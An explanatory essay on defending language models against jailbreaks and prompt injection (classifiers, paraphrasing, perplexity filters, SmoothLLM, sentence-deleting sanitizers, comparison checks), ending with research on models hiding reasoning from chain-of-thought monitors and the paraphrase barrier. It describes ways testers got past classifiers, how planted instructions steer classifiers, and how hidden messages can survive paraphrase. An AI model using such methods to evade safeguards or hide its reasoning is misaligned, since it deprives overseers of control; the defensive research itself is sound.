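The service in the first row exceeds its limit twentyfold. The second row could describe the office that forwards questions to a librarian. Hardly anyone has a reason to send that office Base64, so blocking it might be sensible. A coding assistant is more like the service in the first row and needs to decode Base64.

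The coding assistant can still use the fact that a message was encoded by sending it to a slower, more accurate detector, which takes more computing time but refuses nobody. The decoded content matters too, since a picture in Base64 is routine but an English instruction to the model is unusual. Someone who wanted only to be understood would have typed the instruction directly.

Detectors that look for suspicious forms need testing on varied harmless text. The scanner for shopping agents raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary carts, but it blocked 6 of 50 harmless texts that Louck and colleagues wrote to be more varied. The six were two Hebrew policy texts, two texts containing blocks of code and two numbered tutorials.

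### Replies that need their prompts

Models can encode their replies too. A detector can decode a Base64 reply without seeing the prompt, but it needs the prompt to decode some other replies. For example, if a user tells a model to write "Tuesday" for yes and "Friday" for no, a detector that receives only the reply "Tuesday" cannot tell that it means yes.

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), had one classifier for prompts and another that received only replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some testers got past it by scattering the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, and others by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones.

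The newer design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then uses it as context for reading the reply as the model writes it. Scattered requests often become visible in the reply, because the model has to put the pieces together to answer. The classifier needs the prompt in its original words. If a pipeline paraphrased the classifier's copy and dropped the instruction about Tuesday, the classifier would have no advantage over one that saw only the reply.

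Running a large exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the final system has two stages. A probe reads the internal states of the target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, during every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A probe may be well suited to encoded text, since a model that answers an encoded request has to represent the request's meaning in its internal states. However, unusual tokens badly weakened the probe that Wolf and colleagues tested.

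Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to look for ways past four versions of the system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single method got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
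|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The counts are small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding two is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is better. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is stronger evidence, although two of them also used newer underlying models.

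The final system's single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,736 hours of testing. No tester found a way to make the system answer all eight questions in comparable detail. But experts outside the paid programme found ways to do this with the two-stage system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic measured the 0.05 percent refusal rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper compares it with 0.38 percent for the original 2025 system. But the rebuilt version of that older design in the table refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement did not come from reading prompts and replies together. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, roughly a hundred times the share that the system refused. In the service with a million exchanges a day, the second stage would check 55,000 of them. Sending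 it all 10,000 harmless Base64 messages as well would add at most 18 percent to its work.

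## Rewriting untrusted prompts and comparing the result with the original

Some attacks depend on an exact choice of words or characters, so they contain nothing to decode. The best-known examples are gibberish strings added to the end of a harmful request. Jain and colleagues tried to disrupt these strings with random retokenization. A search program builds such a string by trying many small changes and keeping those that make the model more likely to comply. Changing a few characters often breaks the string, so a defender who rewords every prompt may disable these attacks without detecting them.

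### Paraphrase and translation

In the same 2023 work, ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before the target model received it. ChatGPT usually restated the request and left out the gibberish, which had no meaning to restate. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Target model | Request with attack string | The same, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
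| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the increase in attack success that the adversarial string had caused. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with nearly all harmful requests even without the string. Alpaca's attack success rate fell slightly because ChatGPT sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

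Paraphrasing also lowered scores on a test of general helpfulness by roughly 10 percent for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 percent for Guanaco. One likely cause is that ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

Translation can serve the same purpose. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes a pipeline that translates prompts from English into German and back, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. "Back-translation" is also the name of the defence described earlier, introduced in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), which reconstructs a prompt from the model's response. The target model then receives this guess at the request, and if it refuses, the system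 refuses the original. In one example, a long role-play about planning a heist was reconstructed as "Steal from a high-value target."

This is a more thorough rewrite than a paraphrase, because the guess is based on the answer rather than the attacker's wording. But it takes at least two more model calls and can also discard innocent context. For example, if a novelist asks for a villain's speech, the guessed request might not mention the novel.

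### Random perturbation

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a cruder change. It makes N copies of a prompt and randomly alters q percent of the characters in each, by inserting characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing a consecutive run. The target model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The method then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

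Let α be the probability that an altered copy fails to get a harmful answer. If the copies are independent, the defence succeeds with probability

Σₜ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a success rate of 99.4 percent. An α of 0.3 gives only 15 percent, which is worse than the 30 percent that a single altered copy would achieve. The vote amplifies whatever the alteration does, so it helps only if the alteration usually breaks the attack.

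Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that an attack string works until k of its characters have changed and never works after that. Real strings are unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for the method.

Without the defense, the gibberish-string attack succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies and scattered replacements, it succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on both. With only two copies, it succeeded 13.9 percent of the time on Vicuna and 3.1 percent on Llama 2.

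The model has to run once for each altered copy of a prompt, and it answers these copies less well than the original. With 20 copies and 5 percent of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote among the altered copies is harmless. They report that it protects about as well as the original method, which is hard to reconcile with their description. If altering the characters breaks an attack, the copies get harmless answers, and the variant would then return the answer to the unaltered attack unless the judge checked that answer too. A harmful answer to the original prompt and harmless answers to its copies would be strong evidence of an attack, but a vote among the copies alone cannot detect that difference.

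### Perplexity filters and the order of the steps

Gibberish is also easy to recognize, because a language model can hardly predict it. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp( −(1/*n*) Σₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) )

where P is the probability that the model assigned to each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 1,000 equally likely ones. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed an early filter of this kind, found that nearly 90 percent of gibberish attack strings exceeded that figure, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

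Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their collection. A second version applied the same idea to each stretch of ten tokens. Both versions caught at least 99 percent of the attacked prompts on all five models tested, but they also flagged 6.3 and 8.9 percent of ordinary instructions, too many to reject outright.

Typing errors can easily cause such false alarms. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), adding one letter to the end of "This film is good" raises its perplexity under the small model GPT-2 from 136.60 to 1,044.97.

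The same example shows why the filter has to run before any rewriting. With a threshold of 1,000, the filter flags the misspelled sentence, but if a spelling corrector or paraphraser runs first, the rewritten sentence scores 136.60 and passes. Repairing a word split with invisible characters has the same effect.

If the paraphraser runs first, it drops the gibberish attack string and the filter receives a fluent harmful request. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold that every plain harmful request in their collection would pass, so most paraphrased attacks would probably pass too. The target model might still refuse, but nobody would learn that the sender had attached an attack string. If the filter runs first, it catches the string, and the pipeline can still paraphrase the prompt afterwards.

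The pipeline that translates into German and back could have the same problem. It includes a sanitizer that deletes Base64 and a perplexity filter whose targets include encoded text. If the sanitizer ran first, the filter would never receive the Base64.

Jain and colleagues recommend combining the two defences by paraphrasing only suspicious prompts. Fewer than one ordinary prompt in ten would then be paraphrased, so a 10 percent loss of quality on those prompts would average less than 1 percent across all ordinary prompts. They also suggest using high perplexity to help identify malicious users, which requires the original text's perplexity score.

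### Results on fluent attacks

Later work tried to make perturbation less destructive. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the random characters with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. It reported a better balance of safety and quality than earlier methods on three kinds of attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) alters a prompt and then repairs it, on the grounds that it is hard to achieve a good balance by alteration alone.

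All these methods have trouble with attacks written in fluent prose, such as a role-play or an invented scenario. The harmful request is part of such a prompt's meaning, so a faithful paraphrase preserves it. The prompt also has normal perplexity.

Pratap and colleagues tested several defences on six recent open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts, nearly all from public collections. Four models refused every prompt even without a defence. The table gives the average attack success rate for all six models and the rates for the two that did not refuse every prompt.

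| Defence | All six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Voting on meaning-preserving rewrites | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Masking words, having the model fill them in, and voting | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

None of the three voting methods helped both vulnerable models. The third halved the rate for Granite but raised it for Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues point out that a model asked to fill the gaps in a role-play fluently is likely to restore it. A method that repairs damaged prompts could easily do the same.

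They also conclude that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, but the evidence is weaker. The 14-point rise was the largest of 30 comparisons, and its p-value was about 0.03 before correcting for multiple comparisons. The results also varied for reasons unrelated to the defences. Gemma, another of the six models, went from 0 to 5 percent behind the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts and so could not have caused the rise.

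The perplexity score never triggered an alarm in 3,000 checks. These checks covered only 100 prompts, each checked for six models at five thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests, but the result agrees with others. Luo and Han found that a perplexity filter alone reduced the success of their five representative attacks by an average of 19.2 percent, about what one would expect if it stopped one attack completely and missed the other four. The filter also reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 8.9 percent. Prompt Guard, a classifier about one eightieth the size of the filter's model, reduced attack success by 54 percent and answer quality by 0.8 percent.

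A perplexity filter is therefore a poor main defence, but it can still provide useful evidence if the service already has a model that can compute the score with little computation. Adding the filter to Luo and Han's best pair of small input guards raised the reduction from 86.7 to 90.2 percent, but it also raised the loss in quality from 9.6 to 12.1 percent because it blocked prompts outright.

### Deleting suspect sentences

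Paraphrasing is a particularly poor defense against prompt injection because the attack is often a plain instruction. A faithful paraphrase keeps the instruction, and the paraphraser may follow it instead of rewriting it. The method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes suspicious sentences and passes on the rest.

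SONAR, a system by Datta and colleagues, uses a small model that judges whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. It compares each sentence of a retrieved document with the user's instruction and with the surrounding sentences. SONAR starts from sentences that clearly do not fit the user's task and deletes them along with closely related neighbours. The small model outputs only scores, so a planted instruction cannot make it generate text. Datta and colleagues report attack success rates near zero and better results than nine other defences.

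The main argument for deleting sentences instead of blocking the whole input is that attackers could also use blocking to keep users from legitimate content. If an assistant rejects a 50-page financial report because of one planted sentence, the user loses the whole report. Anyone who can comment on a public web page could stop assistants from reading it.

Deleting suspected instructions can damage honest text. A medical leaflet might describe a drug's benefits and then say "Do not give it to children." If a sanitizer mistook this warning for a planted command and deleted it, the remaining text would be fluent but dangerously wrong, and the user would have no reason to suspect a gap. The assistant should at least tell the user that something is missing. Deletion can also miss attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found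 that forged data containing no instruction gets past many defences that look for instructions.

A sanitizer that deletes a sentence without reporting it also lets an attacker keep submitting new versions. How much this matters depends on how well the sanitizer handles attacks its designers did not anticipate, which Khan and P (2026) measured in *Antares-Smaug*.

One study tested Laya, a model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability for each of several named options, such as whether a support ticket is positive, neutral or negative. The study altered 566 synthetic items in 81 ways and counted how often an alteration produced the answer the attacker wanted or, if the attack had no target answer, made a correct answer wrong. The results below are for a version of Laya whose training included some injected sentences.

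One sanitizer removes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes, collapses repeated words and deletes sentences that match a list of typical injection phrases. Khan and P wrote it using only four families of attack and recorded a fingerprint of the code before they had any results on the other families. They wrote a second, broader sanitizer with the full list of attacks in mind.

| Attack | No defence | Frozen sanitizer | Informed sanitizer |
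|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and planted labels (used to write the frozen one) | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Character noise and filler text (used to write the frozen one) | 17.5% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| New sentence attacks | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| New Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| New floods of text | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

The frozen sanitizer cut the sentence attacks it was built from by 72 percent, but new ones by only 27 percent. The informed sanitizer did much better than the frozen one on new sentences and Unicode tricks. A developer who tests a sanitizer only on known attacks will therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

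Neither sanitizer lowered the accuracy of this version of Laya on unaltered items. This is weak evidence that deletion is harmless, because short synthetic items are unlikely to contain legitimate sentences that resemble an injection. Messages to a help desk that receives questions about prompt injection would be a harder test.

Khan and P then let the attacker choose the best of 34 new strings for each item. With the frozen sanitizer in place, a single string succeeded about 18 percent of the time and the best of the 34 succeeded 84.2 percent of the time. Without a sanitizer, the figures were 23 and 87 percent, so the sanitizer provided almost no protection against a persistent attacker.

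An alarm would change this. If each attempt had even a 10 percent chance of alerting the operator, independently of the others, 34 attempts would have a 97 percent chance of raising at least one alarm. The system can delete the sentence, keep a copy and alert only the operator, since a visible rejection would help the sender learn what to avoid.

### Comparing two copies

A pipeline can also run the model on both the original prompt and a rewritten copy, and raise an alarm if the results differ too much.

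This idea came from image recognition, where attackers make tiny changes to a picture to make a classifier mislabel it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed simplifying the picture, for example by using fewer shades or smoothing out isolated pixels. The classifier's prediction should be nearly the same before and after if the picture is ordinary, but will often change if it has been altered. In a follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) detected a strong set of attacks with 98.8 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.5 percent on small colour photographs.

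*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to prompts. It makes several variants of a prompt, collects the target model's responses and measures how much they diverge. Small changes tend to break attack prompts, so some variants may get a refusal and others a harmful answer, while variants of a benign question mostly get similar answers. JailGuard flags the prompt if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

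JailGuard was 86.14 percent accurate on text. Its accuracy on harmless inputs was over 80 percent, so it may have flagged almost one in five of them. At that rate, the 9,900 benign messages in the earlier example could produce nearly 2,000 false alarms. JailGuard's settings also depend on the target model, and Zhang and colleagues recommend retuning them for each system.

Checks that compare responses to rewritten prompts must also include the response to the original. If the model refuses every rewritten version of an attack, those responses all agree, and only the response to the original differs.

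JailGuard normally uses eight variants, although Zhang and colleagues found that four worked nearly as well. *SALLIE* (2026) points out that both JailGuard and SmoothLLM require repeated model calls. For a chat assistant that writes long answers, even four extra runs may require too much computation for routine use.

### A worked case

Checking only one transformed copy takes less computation. Suppose an office uses a model to sort messages into "urgent", "routine" and "spam". Someone writes about a squeaky chair and adds a sentence claiming that a supervisor has already marked the message urgent.

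The model reads the original and gives probabilities of 0.90 for urgent, 0.08 for routine and 0.02 for spam. A program then deletes the three category names wherever they occur in a copy of the message. On this copy, the model gives 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The shift between the two answers is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ × (0.70 + 0.67 + 0.03) = 0.70

To set a threshold, the office runs both versions of 1,000 ordinary messages and finds the value that only 50 of the shifts exceed. The check will then raise false alarms on about 5 percent of similar messages. If the threshold is 0.30, the program holds the squeaky chair message for a person to read, because its shift is well above that.

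An honest message about a burst pipe might also contain the word "urgent". Deleting the word should change little, because the pipe is reason enough to hurry. But if someone writes only "Please call me, it's urgent", that word is the only evidence of urgency, so deleting it may cause the check to raise a false alarm.

Running the check on all 10,000 messages takes 20,000 model runs instead of 10,000. The two runs for each message can happen at the same time, so the check mainly adds computation rather than delay. The office could avoid most of the extra runs by checking the second copy only when the first answer is "urgent", since that is the answer an attacker would want to fake. If one message in ten gets that answer, the total falls to 11,000 runs. The office would then need to set the threshold using only ordinary messages marked urgent, which probably shift more than others.

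### How the checks did on new data

Khan and P tested this deletion check and several others. The table gives each check's AUROC for telling successfully attacked items from clean ones, for two groups of attacks that Khan and P had not used to build the defences. They set each threshold to give 5 percent false alarms on familiar data, then measured the actual false-alarm rate on a set with twelve unfamiliar categories and a set in other languages. The last column gives the share of successful new attacks that the check flagged on those two sets.

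| Check | AUROC, sentence attacks and similar | AUROC, Unicode tricks and filler text | False alarms on new data | Attacks flagged on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the option names | 0.95 | 0.46 | 8% | 67% |
| Reverse the order of the options | 0.74 | 0.83 | 18% | 46% |
| Remove one sentence at a time | 0.71 | 0.66 | 14% | 20% |
| Flag low confidence, with no second copy | 0.69 | 0.84 | 15% | 45% |

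Deleting the option names works well on sentence attacks because those attacks depend on the names. A command that named no option changed the answer to the attacker's choice only 2 percent of the time. Unicode tricks damage the text without naming an option, so the check has nothing relevant to delete and does no better than chance. Flagging low confidence works much better on them and needs no extra run.

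If an office used both checks, their false alarms would partly add up, and even one check raises many. For 9,900 benign messages, a false alarm rate of 5 percent means 495 false alarms, 8 percent means 792 and 18 percent means 1,782. The two new sets contained only 220 items, so the difference between 5 and 8 percent amounts to about seven items and could partly be chance, but the rise to 18 percent is too large to be explained that way. An office that adds a category or starts receiving messages in another language should set its thresholds again.

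Khan and P tested the checks with fixed strings, but attackers who know a defence do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that attackers can also get past the comparison check for images. Comparison checks are vulnerable because they rely on the transformation to disrupt the attack. If an attack has the same effect on both copies, the results match and the check misses it.

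Disagreement between the original and rewritten copies is therefore useful evidence of an attack. Agreement is only weak evidence that a message is safe, so a pipeline should still run its other detectors when the copies agree. Choosing the transformation at random for each message should make attacks harder, since an attack then has to survive several transformations instead of one.

Alarms on failed attempts also help, but only if the attacker has to practise on the live system. The strings that worked best on the public version of Laya were largely the same as those that worked best on the version Khan and P had trained further (rank correlation 0.95). An attacker could therefore do most of the practising on a private copy of the public model without alerting the operator.

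## Paraphrasing a model's reasoning to block hidden messages

Most of the rewriting described so far changes text from outside the model, but a pipeline can also rewrite what the model writes for itself. A language model does only a fixed amount of step-by-step computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This makes its chain of thought useful to a monitor, a detector that watches a model for signs of misbehaviour. But a model might write some of those results in a form that it can use and its overseer can't read, which researchers call encoded reasoning.

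Encoded reasoning is worse for a monitor than a chain of thought that is merely inaccurate. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators show that the model cannot carry out some dangerous plan, such as copying itself off a company's servers, without writing out the steps. Then they show that a monitor would catch those steps. The argument still holds if the model also writes things that had no effect on its answer, but it fails if the model can write the dangerous steps in a hidden form.

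### Three ways to hide information

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused abilities. A model sends a hidden message when it places information it already has, such as a number in its prompt, in ordinary-looking text for a reader who knows where to look. In openly illegible reasoning, the model works on a problem in visibly strange text that other readers cannot follow. In steganographic reasoning, the model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another.

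A monitor can at least notice illegible text, while the other two look innocent. A hidden message alone does not let the model do any extra reasoning, but it could pass information to another model or to a later session of the same one.

Reasoning can become illegible without any intention to hide. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which often rewards only a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this training does not limit how far the reasoning can drift from ordinary language, because the reward ignores the reasoning text. Training on worked examples does limit this drift, because the model has to imitate the examples.

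Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they suggest that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof does not establish this, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect English and almost never made a mistake would count as having drifted very far from people, who make mistakes.

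Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative about reasoning itself. They trained three small models on school mathematics and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the three, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on worked examples. The third could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no difference. When they repeated the reinforcement learning with different random seeds, the resulting copies of the first two models also had trouble following one another's reasoning. The reasoning seems to drift in a different direction each time, so a monitor or paraphraser that can read one model's reasoning may not be able to read another's.

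Guo et al. (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that frontier models can reason accurately in well-known ciphers such as ROT13 but struggle in rarer ones. Training that penalizes particular words may lead models to encode their reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports that models trained this way substituted other words and kept solving the task by the same method.

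### What models can do now

Schulz and colleagues measured how easily models learn each of the three abilities. In a typical test of steganographic reasoning, the model had to answer an ordinary question while keeping track of a second problem, such as which of five cups a ball is under after a series of moves. The table shows the results when the visible task was an ordinary question.

| How the model learned | Hidden messages | Openly illegible reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
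|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt (8 models) | Accurate and inconspicuous in several cases | Only GPT-5.5 did better than with no reasoning | No model did better than with no reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning (1 model) | Near-perfect after about 100 steps | Near-perfect almost at once | 69% accurate after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% |
| Training on worked examples (6 models) | 300 to 2,100 steps | At most 200 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps in 6 of 11 tests, not learned in the other 5 |

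When models failed at steganographic reasoning, they usually got the first few hidden values right and guessed the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and then wrote them down, which amounts to sending a hidden message. To reason in the hidden text, a model would have to read back each value to calculate the next, while also writing a sensible answer to a different question.

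The exception was a packing task in which the model tries several selections of items and makes many arbitrary choices. After reading a description of the hiding method, GPT-5.5 solved 92 percent of the hidden problems, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer without reasoning. The other eight models failed. Reinforcement learning also produced the skill, even in one large model whose reward depended only on the final answer. When the researchers altered one hidden value, most of the successful models carried the error forward, which suggests that they were calculating from the text.

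Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Their models had explicit instructions or training that a deployed model would probably lack, so their failures are reassuring. But the researchers tested the strongest models only with prompts, and within each kind of test only the more capable model succeeded. Ordinary agent work also involves many arbitrary choices, so the packing task may be less unusual than it looks.

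Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models had surprisingly little control over their chains of thought, which suggests that they would struggle to disguise them. This result is also reassuring, but it is already somewhat dated. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) cites a later finding by Wang and colleagues that this control increased during reinforcement learning in Astra-class models. In the paper's own experiments, training a model to reason in a persona's style made it disclose less, although tasks that needed a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

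### The paraphrase barrier

*Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) proposed blocking encoded reasoning by paraphrasing it before the model can use it. The reasoning model pauses after writing part of its chain of thought, perhaps a paragraph, and a second model that the developer trusts paraphrases that part. Software then replaces the original with the paraphrase in the reasoning model's context. It must also discard the internal states that the model stored while writing the original, or the model could still use them. The reasoning model then continues from the question and the paraphrase, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer.

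Suppose the model uses the choice between two synonyms to record a yes or a no. The paraphraser chooses its own word without regard to the code, so the record is lost, but the model can still use the paragraph's stated content. An active warden treats the prisoners' letters the same way, except that here the sender and the receiver are the same model.

Paraphrasing has no effect within a stretch of reasoning, because the model can read its own words until the paraphrase replaces them. Shorter stretches leave less room for hidden reasoning but interrupt the model more often.

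Roger and Greenblatt want the paraphraser to be weaker than the reasoning model, because a paraphraser that could read a hidden message might also preserve it. In most of their tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote text from GPT-4. At the prices and speeds of October 2023, paraphrasing would have added about 5 percent to the cost of generating text and about 50 percent to the delay.

They also showed that encoded reasoning could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5 to give political opinions that matched the user's, which required a small calculation about past US elections. The model matched the user 54 percent of the time when it had to answer directly, and 80 percent of the time when it first wrote one of 18 bland opening sentences, chosen according to the result of the calculation. Opening sentences chosen at random did not help. Even with direct training, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately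 in two of the six attempts.

### Bits per kilobyte

Since the models of 2023 probably did not encode their reasoning on their own, Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against hiding methods that they had built themselves. An encoding program receives a question and a random string of *n* bits, and writes an answer that hides the string. The paraphraser rewrites the answer. A decoding program that knows the method then tries to recover the string. If it recovers the whole string in a fraction *f* of trials, the estimated number of bits that get through is

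C = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*))

For example, a 30-bit string that survives 5 percent of the time gives a capacity of about 1.2 bits. The formula counts every failed recovery as carrying no information, so it leaves out what partly surviving strings carry, but two other ways of estimating the capacity gave similar results.

Roger and Greenblatt tried six hiding methods, two of them adapted from watermarks for AI text, on 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics questions. Some methods hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. For comparison, Llama 2's answers to the mathematics questions averaged 807 bytes and contained about 521 bits of unpredictability, which is roughly how much information could be hidden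 in them.

The low figure depends on two conditions. The paraphraser has to read the question and keep only what helps to answer it, dropping irrelevant details that might carry a message. Something also has to penalize answers that look suspicious, because a conspicuous message can be long enough to be worth sending even if the paraphraser usually catches it. Suppose the decoder recognizes a 30-bit message 90 percent of the time, and the paraphraser independently recognizes and removes it 90 percent of the time. On average, 30 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.7 bits get through. If both rates are 50 percent, 7.5 bits get through.

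At 3 bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of reasoning could carry 300 bits, about as much as 37 characters of plain text. That is very little for a detailed plan, but a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit. The 3-bit figure is an estimate based on particular hiding methods, and better ones may exist. The encoding and decoding programs could share secrets in advance and run long calculations, which a model might not be able to do internally. But after long reinforcement learning, a model might find methods that people would not think of. It might also be so much more capable than the paraphraser that the rewriting ruins its work.

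In these tests, paraphrasing barely affected the mathematics answers but reduced performance on general instructions by about 8 percent. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) ran an experiment closer to the barrier, replacing models' earlier reasoning with a paraphrase of similar length and having them continue the task. The models succeeded in 68 of 69 runs with the original reasoning and 59 of 69 with the paraphrase.

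Hristov's main experiment used shorter rewrites that were meant to keep decisions, numbers and doubts. Models succeeded in 165 of 174 runs with the original reasoning and 166 with the short version. The comparison is not quite fair because a judge model had already screened out unfaithful rewrites, but it suggests that paraphrasing need not hurt performance if it keeps the details that matter.

### What survives a faithful paraphrase

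A model's choice of example, like the order of places in a story, can carry a message through a faithful paraphrase, and a weak paraphraser may not be able to think of a different example. Roger and Greenblatt describe a harder case, a large prime number used in cryptography. The paraphraser might suspect that the number hides something but be unable to generate another that works. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing unusual choices, for instance by expecting the model to use a standard example where there is one.

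*Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) showed that messages hidden in patterns of reasoning survive ordinary paraphrasing better than messages hidden in particular words. Telling the paraphraser which pattern to remove lowered the accuracy of the recovered messages by 58 to 72 percentage points. However, a defender will rarely know the pattern in advance, and removing it may also remove steps that the model needs. Anwar and colleagues also argue that paraphrasing by a language model cannot reliably remove encoded content from every type of channel.

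Openly illegible reasoning poses a different problem because a paraphraser that cannot understand a passage may drop it or invent a meaning for it. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment by Jose in which removing illegible passages considerably lowered models' performance, so the models were apparently using them. Schulz adds that models might reason in concepts that people do not have, and that this reasoning might look to us like advanced mathematics does to a layperson. A paraphraser weaker than the reasoning model would probably damage such reasoning too.

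### Which version the monitor should read

The reasoning model must read the paraphrase for the barrier to work, but the monitor does not have to. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, from tests by the evaluation group METR, that includes the words "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." This is plainly not ordinary reasoning. A fluent paraphraser might turn it into a sensible sentence, and a monitor that received only that sentence would have no reason to look further.

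Odd wording is fairly weak evidence of concealment, because ordinary reinforcement learning can produce it. But it is good evidence that the monitor may not understand the reasoning, which an overseer needs to know whatever the cause.

Paraphrasing hurts detection less when the evidence is in what the model says rather than how it says it. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, found that a monitor caught 91 percent of 33 cases of cheating by AI agents when it read the original reasoning and 85 percent when it read a neutral paraphrase, a difference of about two cases that could easily be due to chance.

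The one good reason to give the monitor a rewritten version is that a model's reasoning may have drifted too far for the monitor to follow. Schulz suggests having a separate model translate such reasoning into plain language. Unlike the output of the paraphraser in the barrier, the translation goes only to the monitor and never to the reasoning model. A company could limit the translator to high-risk situations. But researchers do not yet know how to check that such a translation is faithful and not merely plausible, so the monitor still needs the original to recognize that the translator may have been guessing.

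When a paraphrasing barrier is running, a monitor needs the paraphrase as well as the original, because the model continues from the paraphrase. Suppose a model that manages an office's files writes "Do not delete the March backup" and the paraphraser drops the word "not". The model may then follow the altered instruction and delete the backup. A monitor that saw only the original would find nothing in the reasoning to explain the deletion.

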